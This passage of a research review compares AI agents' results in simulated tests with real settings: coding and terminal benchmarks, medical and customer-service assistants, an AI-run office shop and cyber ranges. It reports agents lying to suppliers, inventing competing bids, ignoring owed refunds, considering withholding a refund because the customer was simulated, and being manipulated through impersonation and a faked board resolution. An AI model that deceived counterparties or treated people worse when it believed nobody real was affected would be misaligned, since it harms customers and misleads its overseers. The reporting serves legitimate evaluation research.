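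In real use, the agent could also ask the developer. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this by shortening the issues in SWE-bench Verified, giving the full versions to a language model that simulated the user, and instructing the agents to ask it questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the success rate it had with full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. All six models did significantly better than when they had short issues and nobody to ask. The simulated user also knew which files needed changes, so it could sometimes give more help than the original issue.

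When they weren't explicitly told to ask questions, the models usually went ahead with the incomplete issue. This comes closer to reliance, because the missing information was available and the agents' habits kept them from asking for it. Even after the user told Qwen 3 Coder which file to change, it searched the code and found the same file again. Vijayvargiya and colleagues thought it seemed to be following a set routine for SWE-bench-style issues.

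### Terminals where the usual method fails

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, September 2026) addressed the problem of missing information more directly, in a study of agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues left the instructions and scoring alone but altered the computer so that the agent's usual method would stop working. The agent had to discover this partway through the task and find another way to finish.

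GPT-5.5 produced the altered tasks. It first attempted each original task eight times. From the records of these attempts, it listed the assumptions the successful method depended on, such as that the agent can write to a certain folder or that a command behaves normally. It then changed the computer to make one of these assumptions false and wrote a new solution.

An altered task stayed in the collection only if the old reference solution failed and the new one worked. GPT-5.5 also had to complete the task at least once in eight fresh attempts, without seeing the new solution. A further check removed tasks where the model had cheated or succeeded without adapting.

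In one task, agents had to count the log-file lines that contained words such as "ERROR". The altered version stored the same text in a different encoding, which put an extra byte between the letters, so an ordinary search found nothing. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini examined the bytes after its search found nothing, decoded the files and counted correctly. In another, the stronger GPT-5.5 repeated its searches and reported zero.

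The table shows how often seven models failed on two of the three sets of tasks. Endless Terminals contributed 140 pairs of original and altered tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2 contributed 87.

| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Endless Terminals, altered | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Terminal-Bench 2, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0% | 25.5% | 11.2% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5% | 38.1% | 24.1% | 53.4% |
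| Kimi-2.6 | 7.3% | 25.3% | 26.2% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.6% | 25.8% | 34.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.4% | 70.6% | 72.0% | 86.7% |
| Grok-4.20 | 28.1% | 64.5% | 60.0% | 83.4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.5% | 76.4% | 78.9% | 93.1% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed nearly twice as often as GPT-5.4-mini on the original Endless Terminals tasks, but it failed less often on the altered tasks, at 25.8% against 38.1% for GPT-5.4-mini. A developer who compared only the original scores would therefore choose GPT-5.4-mini.

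These failure rates measure what happens when a change defeats the agent's method, not how often such changes occur in practice. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, rated 72% of the changes 4 or 5 out of 5 for plausibility. The researchers also chose the final tasks to include a range of difficulties, so a different mix would have given different averages.

The altered tasks are solvable, but they could still be harder than the originals. To examine this, Singh and colleagues described the change in the instructions, without advice on how to deal with it. On Endless Terminals, the models then regained 71.7% of their lost success on average, so most of the loss came from failing to work out what had changed. Some of that failure reflects added difficulty, because even an agent without fixed habits has to find the cause of an unexpected error.

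Agents that recognised a problem didn't always find a way around it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the problem in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 found a workaround in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

### Training on altered terminals

Singh and colleagues also trained comparison agents from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Each agent practised on 8,000 tasks with the same training method. The table gives success rates on the Endless Terminals test pairs, none of which appeared in training.

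| Training tasks | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| 8,000 original | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| 4,000 original, plus altered versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| 4,000 original, plus altered versions of the same 4,000 | 59.8% | 29.5% |

Training only on original tasks improved both scores, but it widened the gap between them from 29.2 to 45.8 points. The agent that also practised on altered versions of other tasks did about equally well on the original tests, and its gap was 28.6 points. The larger gap can be divided in the same way as DEBiT's loss without sliding:

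45.8 = 28.6 + 17.2

The 17.2 points are the best estimate of how much the first agent relied on conditions that had always held in its training. The other 28.6 points may come from harder tasks or from reliance that the varied training didn't remove.

Singh and colleagues' terminal study isolates reliance better than METR's study or Kim and colleagues' *RealSWE*. METR changed the judge but not the agent's work, and *RealSWE* sometimes removed information that a correct solution needed. The terminal study kept the goal and scoring the same, confirmed that each altered task had a solution, and compared agents that were about equally good at the original tasks.

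The estimate applies to a small model and to one source of altered tasks. GPT-5.5 generated the changes for both training and testing, so the agent may have learned to expect the kinds of changes that GPT-5.5 tends to make. On TB-Lite, a separate and harder set, the best of these agents completed only 5.0% of altered tasks, up from 2.7% with ordinary training. For the larger Qwen3-14B, training on altered tasks raised success on the altered Endless Terminals tests from 24.6% to 35.5%.

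Varied environments helped, and so did a training method called ECHO, which also teaches the agent to predict what the terminal will print. An agent trained with ECHO on only the original tasks scored 26.3% on the altered tests. It scored 68.7% on the original tests, so part of its advantage on the altered ones may come from being a better agent overall.

The researchers improved the agent further by making it label each command with its purpose, such as inspecting, diagnosing or verifying. An agent trained this way on original and altered versions of the same tasks completed 37.9% of the altered test tasks. The researchers then rewarded the agent for diagnosing failures and attempting new fixes. It responded to 88.2% of failures with a diagnosis or a revision, up from 31.5%, but more of its commands failed and its success on altered tasks dropped to 25.1%.

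## Assistants tested with simulated users and clean requests

An assistant that serves customers or patients has to get the facts from them. They leave out details they don't know are important, misread questions, lose patience, or write in a language the developer never tested. Most tests remove these difficulties. Of the four kinds of simplification, this one mainly affects what the assistant observes.

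Developers keep tests cheap, repeatable and safe by either giving the assistant a complete written case or having it talk to a simulated user, a language model that plays the human's part from a script.

### The Oxford medical study

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), a group led from the University of Oxford, measured what happens when real people replace the written case. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, first released as a preprint in April 2025, they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants imagined being the patient in a scenario they read, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. They then chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led to the choice.

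Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. Each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave each model the full scenario and asked it the same questions directly. The table shows how often the models were right, and how often they mentioned a relevant condition while talking to participants.

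| Model | Relevant condition, full case | Relevant condition, in conversation | Right course of action, full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. Participants who used the models chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

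### Where the correct answers went

The models averaged 94.9% on relevant conditions with the full case and 68.6% in conversation. Taking 34.5% as the participants' score, the loss divides into two parts:

94.9 − 34.5 = (94.9 − 68.6) + (68.6 − 34.5)

60.4 = 26.3 + 34.1

The first 26 points of the drop came before the assistant had mentioned any correct condition. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the assistant.

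This part of the loss looks like reliance on a complete description. Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask, and the task therefore doesn't require a complete first message. But missing information can't explain the whole loss. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

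The other 34 points were lost after the assistant had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the correct suggestions. Participants chose wrongly, but the assistant contributed to the error by giving a mix of correct and incorrect suggestions to people who lacked the knowledge to tell them apart.

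This comparison doesn't strictly measure a sim-to-real gap, because one score grades the model's answer and the other grades the participant's. To measure reliance, the researchers would also have needed to test a comparison assistant, such as one trained to interview patients, on the same scenarios. The participants were also healthy people working from a script. Someone with a real headache doesn't have to remember the symptoms from a page, but may be too frightened to describe them well.

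The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably score higher on the full cases. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether people would benefit from that improvement. Their figures give a reason for doubt, because GPT-4o and Llama 3 already scored above 94% on relevant conditions, which left little to gain from more medical knowledge.

### Simulated patients

To test whether simulated users would reveal the problem, Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each participant, ten times for every combination of model and scenario. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of the 300 conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3%.

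On average, the simulated users reproduced more than half of the 60-point drop in accuracy at identifying conditions. A developer who ran only this simulation would have learned that accuracy falls when the assistant talks to a patient, but not by how much.

Simulated users were much worse at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. For each model, the researchers calculated how much the human score rose across scenarios for each one-point rise in the simulated score. A value of 1 would mean that the two scores rose equally. For the course of action, the values were 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. For the conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01.

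These estimates come from ten scenarios per model, and the margins of error are wide enough to allow a moderate relationship in some cases. The simulated patients also varied less than people, who disagreed when given the same scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions predicted the human results no better. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

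### People in place of simulated customers

Customer service allows a cleaner comparison, because the same program can score conversations with people and with simulated users. Tau-bench, a widely used test from 2024, has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The simulated customer has a script with a goal and some private facts, such as an order number. The agent has the company's rules, along with tools for reading and changing the company's database. Afterwards, a program checks whether the database is in the expected state.

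In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a removal test on all 165 tasks. They kept GPT-5.2 as the agent and replaced the simulated customer with 451 people, collecting three conversations per task. They also ran the tasks with 31 simulated users.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. This 14-point gap is larger than chance would explain in 495 human conversations, but it is the largest of 31, so it overstates what a developer should typically expect.

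The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. A simulated customer often began with a full name, an email address and an order number, where a person might only ask for help with a return. When something went wrong, people complained, while GPT-4o more often suggested another approach.

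These differences in manner didn't always produce large differences in results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between the agent's success rates with people and with each simulated user. The average gap was 9.6 points for GPT-4o and 17.2 for GPT-5.1, compared with 8.1 between different groups of people. A developer who happened to choose GPT-4o would have estimated the agent's success fairly well, even though the simulated customer was far too polite.

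A simulated customer that makes the agent fail more often isn't necessarily more realistic. The agent succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor grasp of the scripts. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. In a small trial, GPT-5-mini's overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100 when it was given instructions based on the human conversations.

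The database check also has weaknesses. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. They couldn't see the database, so some may have missed real mistakes. But the disagreement is large enough that a success rate of 63.6% doesn't mean 63.6% of customers got what they wanted.

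### Who made the mistake

The 14 points could reflect either reliance on cooperative customers or harder conversations. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) looked at the failures themselves in *Lost in Simulation*. They gave 18 of the shop tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, in eight groups of about 40 and one of 22. The agent was always GPT-4o.

The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and decided who was responsible for each failure. With people, the user was responsible in 28 cases, the agent in 11 and both in five. With simulated users, the user was responsible in 18 cases, the agent in 22 and both in one. So most failures with people began with a misunderstanding or an instruction the person hadn't fully carried out. A developer working only with simulated users would see such failures less often.

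The agent is still at fault in some of those cases, since a good shop assistant reads an order back before changing it and would catch some of the customer's mistakes. But the experiment causes some of the mistakes itself. A participant who overlooks half a sentence of the script asks for the wrong exchange, while a real customer knows which shoes they want. Agents may therefore score lower with role-playing participants than with real customers.

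Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulated users make hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the US participants on tasks where it had always failed with a simulated user, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Part of this pattern may come from the method, because the researchers had sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in five has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so the agent could probably have succeeded with a simulated user on some of the tasks it always failed. Engstrom and colleagues found a similar error in the matching of the two ImageNet collections. New simulated runs on the 18 tasks would show how much of the difference is real.

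Averaged over all levels, the gap was small. Success was 50% with simulated users, a rate the researchers had chosen the tasks to produce, and 45.2% with US participants. Success differed more between groups of participants. It was 50.6% with white speakers of standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI.

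This is better evidence of reliance than the overall gap, because the tasks and the agent were the same and exchanging a pair of shoes doesn't require standard English. The agent also made the right kind of change with the wrong details more often for the second group, in 39.0% of conversations against 25.2%. But the researchers couldn't assign people a dialect at random, and the two groups may have differed in how they handled the scripts. The differences between young Americans and the participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria were small enough to be due to chance.

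### An agent trained with difficult customers

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) includes the comparison agent that the other studies lack. It describes a program that writes extra instructions for the simulated customer, such as to leave the order number out of the first message or to answer only one question at a time. An evolutionary search improved the program by rewarding it for conversations that resembled real ones and covered the range of human behaviour. Human judges took the resulting customers for people 80.4% of the time, about as often as they judged real people to be human. They took the standard simulated customer for a person 46.5% of the time.

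The researchers then trained two copies of the same model, Gemma 4, on successful customer-service conversations. One copy learned only from conversations with standard simulated customers, and the other from a mixture that included the varied ones. Both copies had the same amount of data and the same training settings. Afterward, 36 people held 239 conversations with the two copies without knowing which was which.

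The agent with standard training succeeded in 29.5% of its conversations, and people reported unwanted actions in 18.6%. The comparison agent succeeded in 36.4%, and people reported unwanted actions in 10.2%. Both agents dealt with human customers, so harder conversations can't explain the 6.9-point difference in success rates. That difference is an estimate of how much the agent with standard training relied on cooperative users.

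This estimate is weak because, with roughly 120 conversations per agent, chance alone could move the difference by about 12 points in either direction. The comparison agent also did better with simulated customers who were impatient, sceptical, confused or incoherent, which makes a real effect more likely. But it still failed nearly two-thirds of the time with people, so reliance on cooperative users explains only a small part of its failures.

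### The right value in the wrong language

Tau-bench's customers write in English, as do the users in most tests of tool use. *Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues, 2026) tests tool use in several languages. Liu and colleagues used its figures for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Next-80B to illustrate the sim-to-real gap. The full comparison covers five models and gives the share of tool calls with errors.

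| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0 | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

A developer who tested only in English would choose Granite, which made the fewest errors, and rank GPT-5 fourth of the five, even though GPT-5 was the best for Chinese customers.

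Often the value was right but in the user's language instead of English. The results for Igbo, a Nigerian language, fit this explanation, because all five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese or Hindi. Training data contains far less Igbo than Chinese, so Igbo should have produced the most errors if the models had trouble understanding the user.

A model that understands a Chinese city name can usually translate it, so the task was possible. The failure therefore looks like reliance on users who write in the software's own language. Whether that judgment is fair to the model depends on what the tool's description says about language. The correct convention isn't obvious. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) examines the same kind of error but counts a value as consistent when it is in the user's language. An agent that always translated into English would do well on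 the first test but badly on this one.

Strict scoring can also mark values as wrong when a user would never notice a problem. In *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs* (2025), 53.1% of the wrong values in the Arabic tests came from differences in translation. In the English tests, 73.6% of the wrong values were paraphrases of the expected value. A search tool would handle many of those, but a database that looks up exact names would not. Training on examples for the specific tools was the most effective remedy, which suggests that the models knew the language but hadn't learned how the tools' values were expected to be written.

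Sometimes the test causes an agent's error. *BabelArena* (2026) translated its tasks from Chinese, and some Chinese text remained in the results its tools return. Its annotators therefore check whether a stray Chinese value appeared earlier in the conversation or the agent produced it unprompted.

*SEATauBench* (2026), an adaptation of tau-bench for Southeast Asia, tests agents with some tool descriptions in Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian or Chinese. Average success fell from 68% when all descriptions were in English to 55% when they were split among English and the other four languages. Most of the drop came with the first added language, when only three tools had their descriptions changed, so success did not fall in proportion to the number of foreign descriptions.

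### Short requests and untidy files

In November 2026 the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs an open-source agent program, released ShellBench, a test that keeps much of the disorder of everyday office work. It has 100 tasks with short requests, and the agent has to find what it needs among emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets, receipts and PDFs. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, the best of 13 models, GPT-6 Astra, completed about six in ten tasks, with a score of 62.5%. The much cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol scored 61.4%.

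Many of the failures on the other four tasks probably had little to do with the untidy files. Missing information in the final answer accounted for 51% of the failures, and in 87% of those cases the agent had already found the information. It could have left that information out just as easily when working in a tidy folder.

The agents were also inconsistent. Rubio-Licht reports that Astra scored 75% in one test and 49% after two repeats. Given its overall score of 62.5%, Astra probably completed 75% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 49% all three times. Each attempt used the same files and requests, so their untidiness can't explain why the agent succeeded in one attempt and failed in another.

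ShellBench may predict success in an office better than a cleaner test would. But it can't show on its own whether agents rely on simplifications, because it has no clean version to compare with. The OpenClaw Foundation could make one by sorting the same files and writing out the same requests in full.

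## A shop run by an agent, in simulation and in an office

Unlike a test of a customer-service agent, a simulated shop doesn't need a customer for the agent to talk to, because a formula can calculate how many drinks people buy. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, built a simulated shop of this kind in early 2025. Soon afterwards it helped Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, open a real shop run by Claude, where customers did things that the formula couldn't represent.

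### Demand from a formula

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulated vending-machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock and sets prices. It can write emails, search the web and check its balance. It instructs a second program to do physical work, such as filling the machine or collecting the cash.

For each product, GPT-4o supplies a typical price, the number of sales to expect at that price, and the price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to a change in price. With an elasticity of −1.5, for example, a price 20% above the typical one cuts sales by about 30%. Once a day, the simulator calculates

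sales = base sales × price effect × weekday × month × weather × variety + random noise

and limits the result to the number of items in the machine. The variety factor rewards a good range of products, but it can halve sales if there are too many.

The agent finds wholesalers through a real search engine and emails them. If the address belongs to an existing company, GPT-4o writes the reply, using information about that company from the web. An order must include the products, quantities, delivery address and an account number, and the goods arrive a few days later. Each tool use moves the clock forward 5 minutes to 5 hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

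The score is the agent's net worth at the end:

net worth = cash + money still in the machine + unsold stock at its purchase price

Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and o3-mini $907. One person who did the task for five hours with the same tools finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run ended at $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing.

This score can overstate how well an agent did, because it counts stock at full cost even if nobody will ever buy it. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more cash than the initial $500, and a different run had the highest net worth.

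### A refrigerator in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the real shop, which consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in the company's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran it for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

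Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool couldn't send real messages. The supply side was therefore still partly staged, but the products, money and customers were real. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees.

The shop lost money, and its value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large number of metal cubes and then offered them for less than it had paid. Under Vending-Bench's scoring, the cubes would have caused no loss until the shop sold one.

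### Mistakes the simulation could have shown

A simulator that tracks costs, prices and demand can reveal pricing errors such as selling below cost, even if its customers don't talk. In Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human, 473 on average against 344, but finished with less because it charged too little. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without finding out what they cost. It also raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

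The strangest episode in the office also had precedents in the simulation. On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning, it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which security staff explained the episode as an April Fool's joke.

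In the simulation, trouble usually began when the agent saw that an order was due that day, tried to stock the machine before the goods had arrived, and got an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. The simulation had already shown, then, that a long-running agent can build on a false belief until it stops doing its job.

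Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode in the office. The setup may have contributed, since the instructions told Claudius it was using email when it was actually using Slack.

For a time, Claudius also told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Agents in Vending-Bench invented facts too, but they couldn't make this mistake because they never had to tell customers how to pay.

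### Customers who asked for discounts

In Vending-Bench, a lower price means less profit per item and more sales, but in the office, one discount led to others. Customers persuaded Claudius on Slack to issue discount codes, and many more people then used the codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

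Customers simulated by a formula also can't make offers. In the office, a customer offered Claudius $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, and the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a refrigerator where employees could take one for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

Even a correct lesson from the simulator could have misled an agent in the office. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that the simulated machine sold more at weekends, which the human player had missed, but an office is probably almost empty on those days.

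Customers elsewhere found similar weaknesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with total sales of more than $14,000. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" with everything priced at $1, and agreed to include a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. It cancelled happy-hour orders after asking Andon Labs for guidance.

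Another customer copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and got the agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. This worked because the software around the agent identified people only by their Slack names. Nobody received a MacBook, because a person still had to approve every purchase.

An agent that makes a profit only when customers can't bargain relies on a simplification, because a shop can be run with customers who do bargain. But the agent did not necessarily learn this reliance from the simulation. Anthropic, which had not trained Claudius to run a shop, suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Vending-Bench's customers never made requests, so a generous agent and a firm one could have earned the same score.

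Adding a simulated customer wouldn't necessarily have exposed the difference, because the language models that played customers in the tau-bench experiments were far more polite than people. The office employees, by contrast, tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, and Andon Labs usually saw several such attempts a day at each of its sites. The company accepts that this makes its tests less realistic. Some of the losses may therefore have come from customers who were more difficult than an ordinary shop's.

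### The second phase

According to a later report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the two companies replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. They also let the agent see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it check a product's cost and delivery time before answering a request. Anthropic considers this one of the most effective changes, though it raised prices and lengthened waits.

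The companies also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit cost the shop the whole sale. Anthropic suspects that the business may have become profitable despite its chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

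Weekly losses became rare, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic kept changing the system throughout, so the separate effects of the new models, tools and instructions can't be measured. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which made the agent's task easier as the agent improved.

People still found new ways to confuse it. Both agents were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A designer of simulated customers would probably not have thought of this case. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage.

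### Three weeks in a newsroom

In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* was the first outside organisation to try the newer version. The newspaper reported, in an account reprinted by To Vima, that the business was bankrupt after three weeks. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the agent started with $1,000 and could spend at most $80 per purchase.

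Reporters talked Claudius into setting every price to zero, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*. They also faked a board resolution, which both Claudius and Seymour Cash accepted. The losses came to more than $1,000.

This resembles a removal test, because a similar system went from customers who had lost interest in tricking it to customers who were eager to try. The system's collapse with the second group suggests that the office profits depended partly on people no longer asking for much. The match is loose, though, because the reporters tested the setups from both phases and were looking for weaknesses. Their result is closer to a worst case than to a forecast for an ordinary workplace.

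### Dishonest suppliers and customers nobody can hurt

Andon Labs used what it learned from its machines to make the simulation harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the new version, which lasts a simulated year and adds delayed deliveries and suppliers who work against the agent's interests. In a further version, Arena, several agents compete, each with one machine. *AutoVend* (2026) lists other simulated businesses that researchers have built since, including online shops and a supermarket.

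Some agents responded to the difficult counterparties with dishonest or unfair tactics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competitor. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 finished the competitive test with a record average balance of $11,182. Opus 5 also invented competing bids and ignored complaints from customers who should have received refunds.

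These agents look like the opposite of Claudius, which could hardly refuse a customer anything. The models are different, so the contrast doesn't prove that the simulation made them harsher. But Petersson described one direct sign that a simulation can do so in *Vending-Bench* (2026), a conference talk. Fable 5 considered withholding a refund for a defective item because the customer was simulated and nobody would be hurt. Money saved this way raises the score, but that higher score is a poor guide to how the agent would treat a real customer with a defective item.

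Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but scored lower. Petersson connects the lower score to Anthropic's decision to remove a part of the training that was meant to teach business skills. If he is right, the earlier models succeeded partly because they were trained specifically for tasks like this one. Nobody has tested his explanation by training the same model with and without that part.

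### Learning from a single shop

Brooks advised builders to test their machines in the real world from the start. That is affordable in a shop this small, where a bad decision may lose no more than the price of a tungsten cube. Spending limits and human approval limited the losses from larger mistakes. Andon Labs had begun with a simulation, however, and the move to the office didn't force the full rebuild that Brooks predicted. Claudius improved with a newer model, better tools and stricter procedures.

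These results can't be used to measure a sim-to-real gap. The first phase was one shop, run for a month by a model that doesn't appear in Backlund and Petersson's results, with different tools and no comparable score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results also varied widely between simulated runs, so a single month in an office is weak evidence of how the same agent would usually do. A proper comparison would run one agent several times with silent simulated customers, several times with simulated customers who haggle, and then in several real shops.

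Andon Labs has moved on to larger businesses because, according to Petersson, vending machines became too easy for the agents. At its café in Stockholm, an agent running on Gemini agreed to a 99% discount and lost money for several months. Its replacement, GPT-5.5, seemed to do better, but the two are hard to compare because Gemini ran the café during the unusual publicity of the opening. GPT-5.5 also defended the café's opening hours on the grounds that it had no sales outside them, although the café had never been open then. That error couldn't show up in a simulation where the vending machine is always open.

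Petersson proposes making such incidents repeatable by copying a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's full history, and continuing from there in simulation. His company tried this with a radio station run by an agent. A listener had asked for a song closely associated with Nazi marches, and Gemini had played it. The researchers repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

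Twenty-five refusals are reassuring, but a model that plays the song one time in ten would still have about a 7% chance of refusing in all 25 trials. The copied history also makes agents much less likely to treat the situation as a simulation, especially in the first few exchanges. Simulated people have to supply the rest of the conversation, so the method is better for testing a single request than a month of bargaining.

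## Security tests that reached live systems

An agent can practise running an office shop with real customers because its mistakes do little harm, but it can't safely practise breaking into real companies' networks. Evaluators usually build practice networks for this instead, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, calls cyber ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* describes them as controlled, simulated networks that mimic real systems. The agent gets a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works on it by itself over many steps.

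An undefended range is easier to attack than a company's network. In a company, a clumsy break-in may set off an alarm, and staff can shut the intruder out. On an undefended range, an agent can make hundreds of clumsy, failed attempts and still get full marks. Designers can restore some of this difficulty. Irregular, which builds security tests for AI developers, describes a scenario in *Addressing Recent Incidents* in which the agent also had to try to avoid detection.

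Cutting a range off from the internet has the opposite effect. Human attackers look things up and download tools, so an agent that can't may score lower than it would in reality. The two omissions could cancel out, in which case a very unrealistic test would have a small sim-to-real gap. Evaluators measuring how much damage a model could do are especially worried about underestimating it, and both AISI and Irregular defend internet access on these grounds.

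### Sixty-six papers on security agents

*SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for security, published between 2018 and 2025. The agents in these papers perform tasks such as defending networks, disguising malware and looking for flaws in websites. The environments were contrived or overly simple in 12 papers, showed some effort at realism in 15, and were realistic enough in 39. The review's conclusion combines the 12 and the 15 to report that 40.9% of the papers used oversimplified environments.

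Two reviewers rated each paper and chose the milder rating when the evidence was unclear, so 12 may be too low. A test can also be "realistic enough" without a working network, since McFadden and colleagues recommend benchmarks where real systems are out of reach.

They infer that agents trained in overly simple environments may not transfer to real ones, and that the failures could be catastrophic. But nobody tested the agents from the 12 papers on a more realistic network, or checked whether the agents from the other 39 did better there. The counts show how common simple environments are, but not how many agents rely on them.

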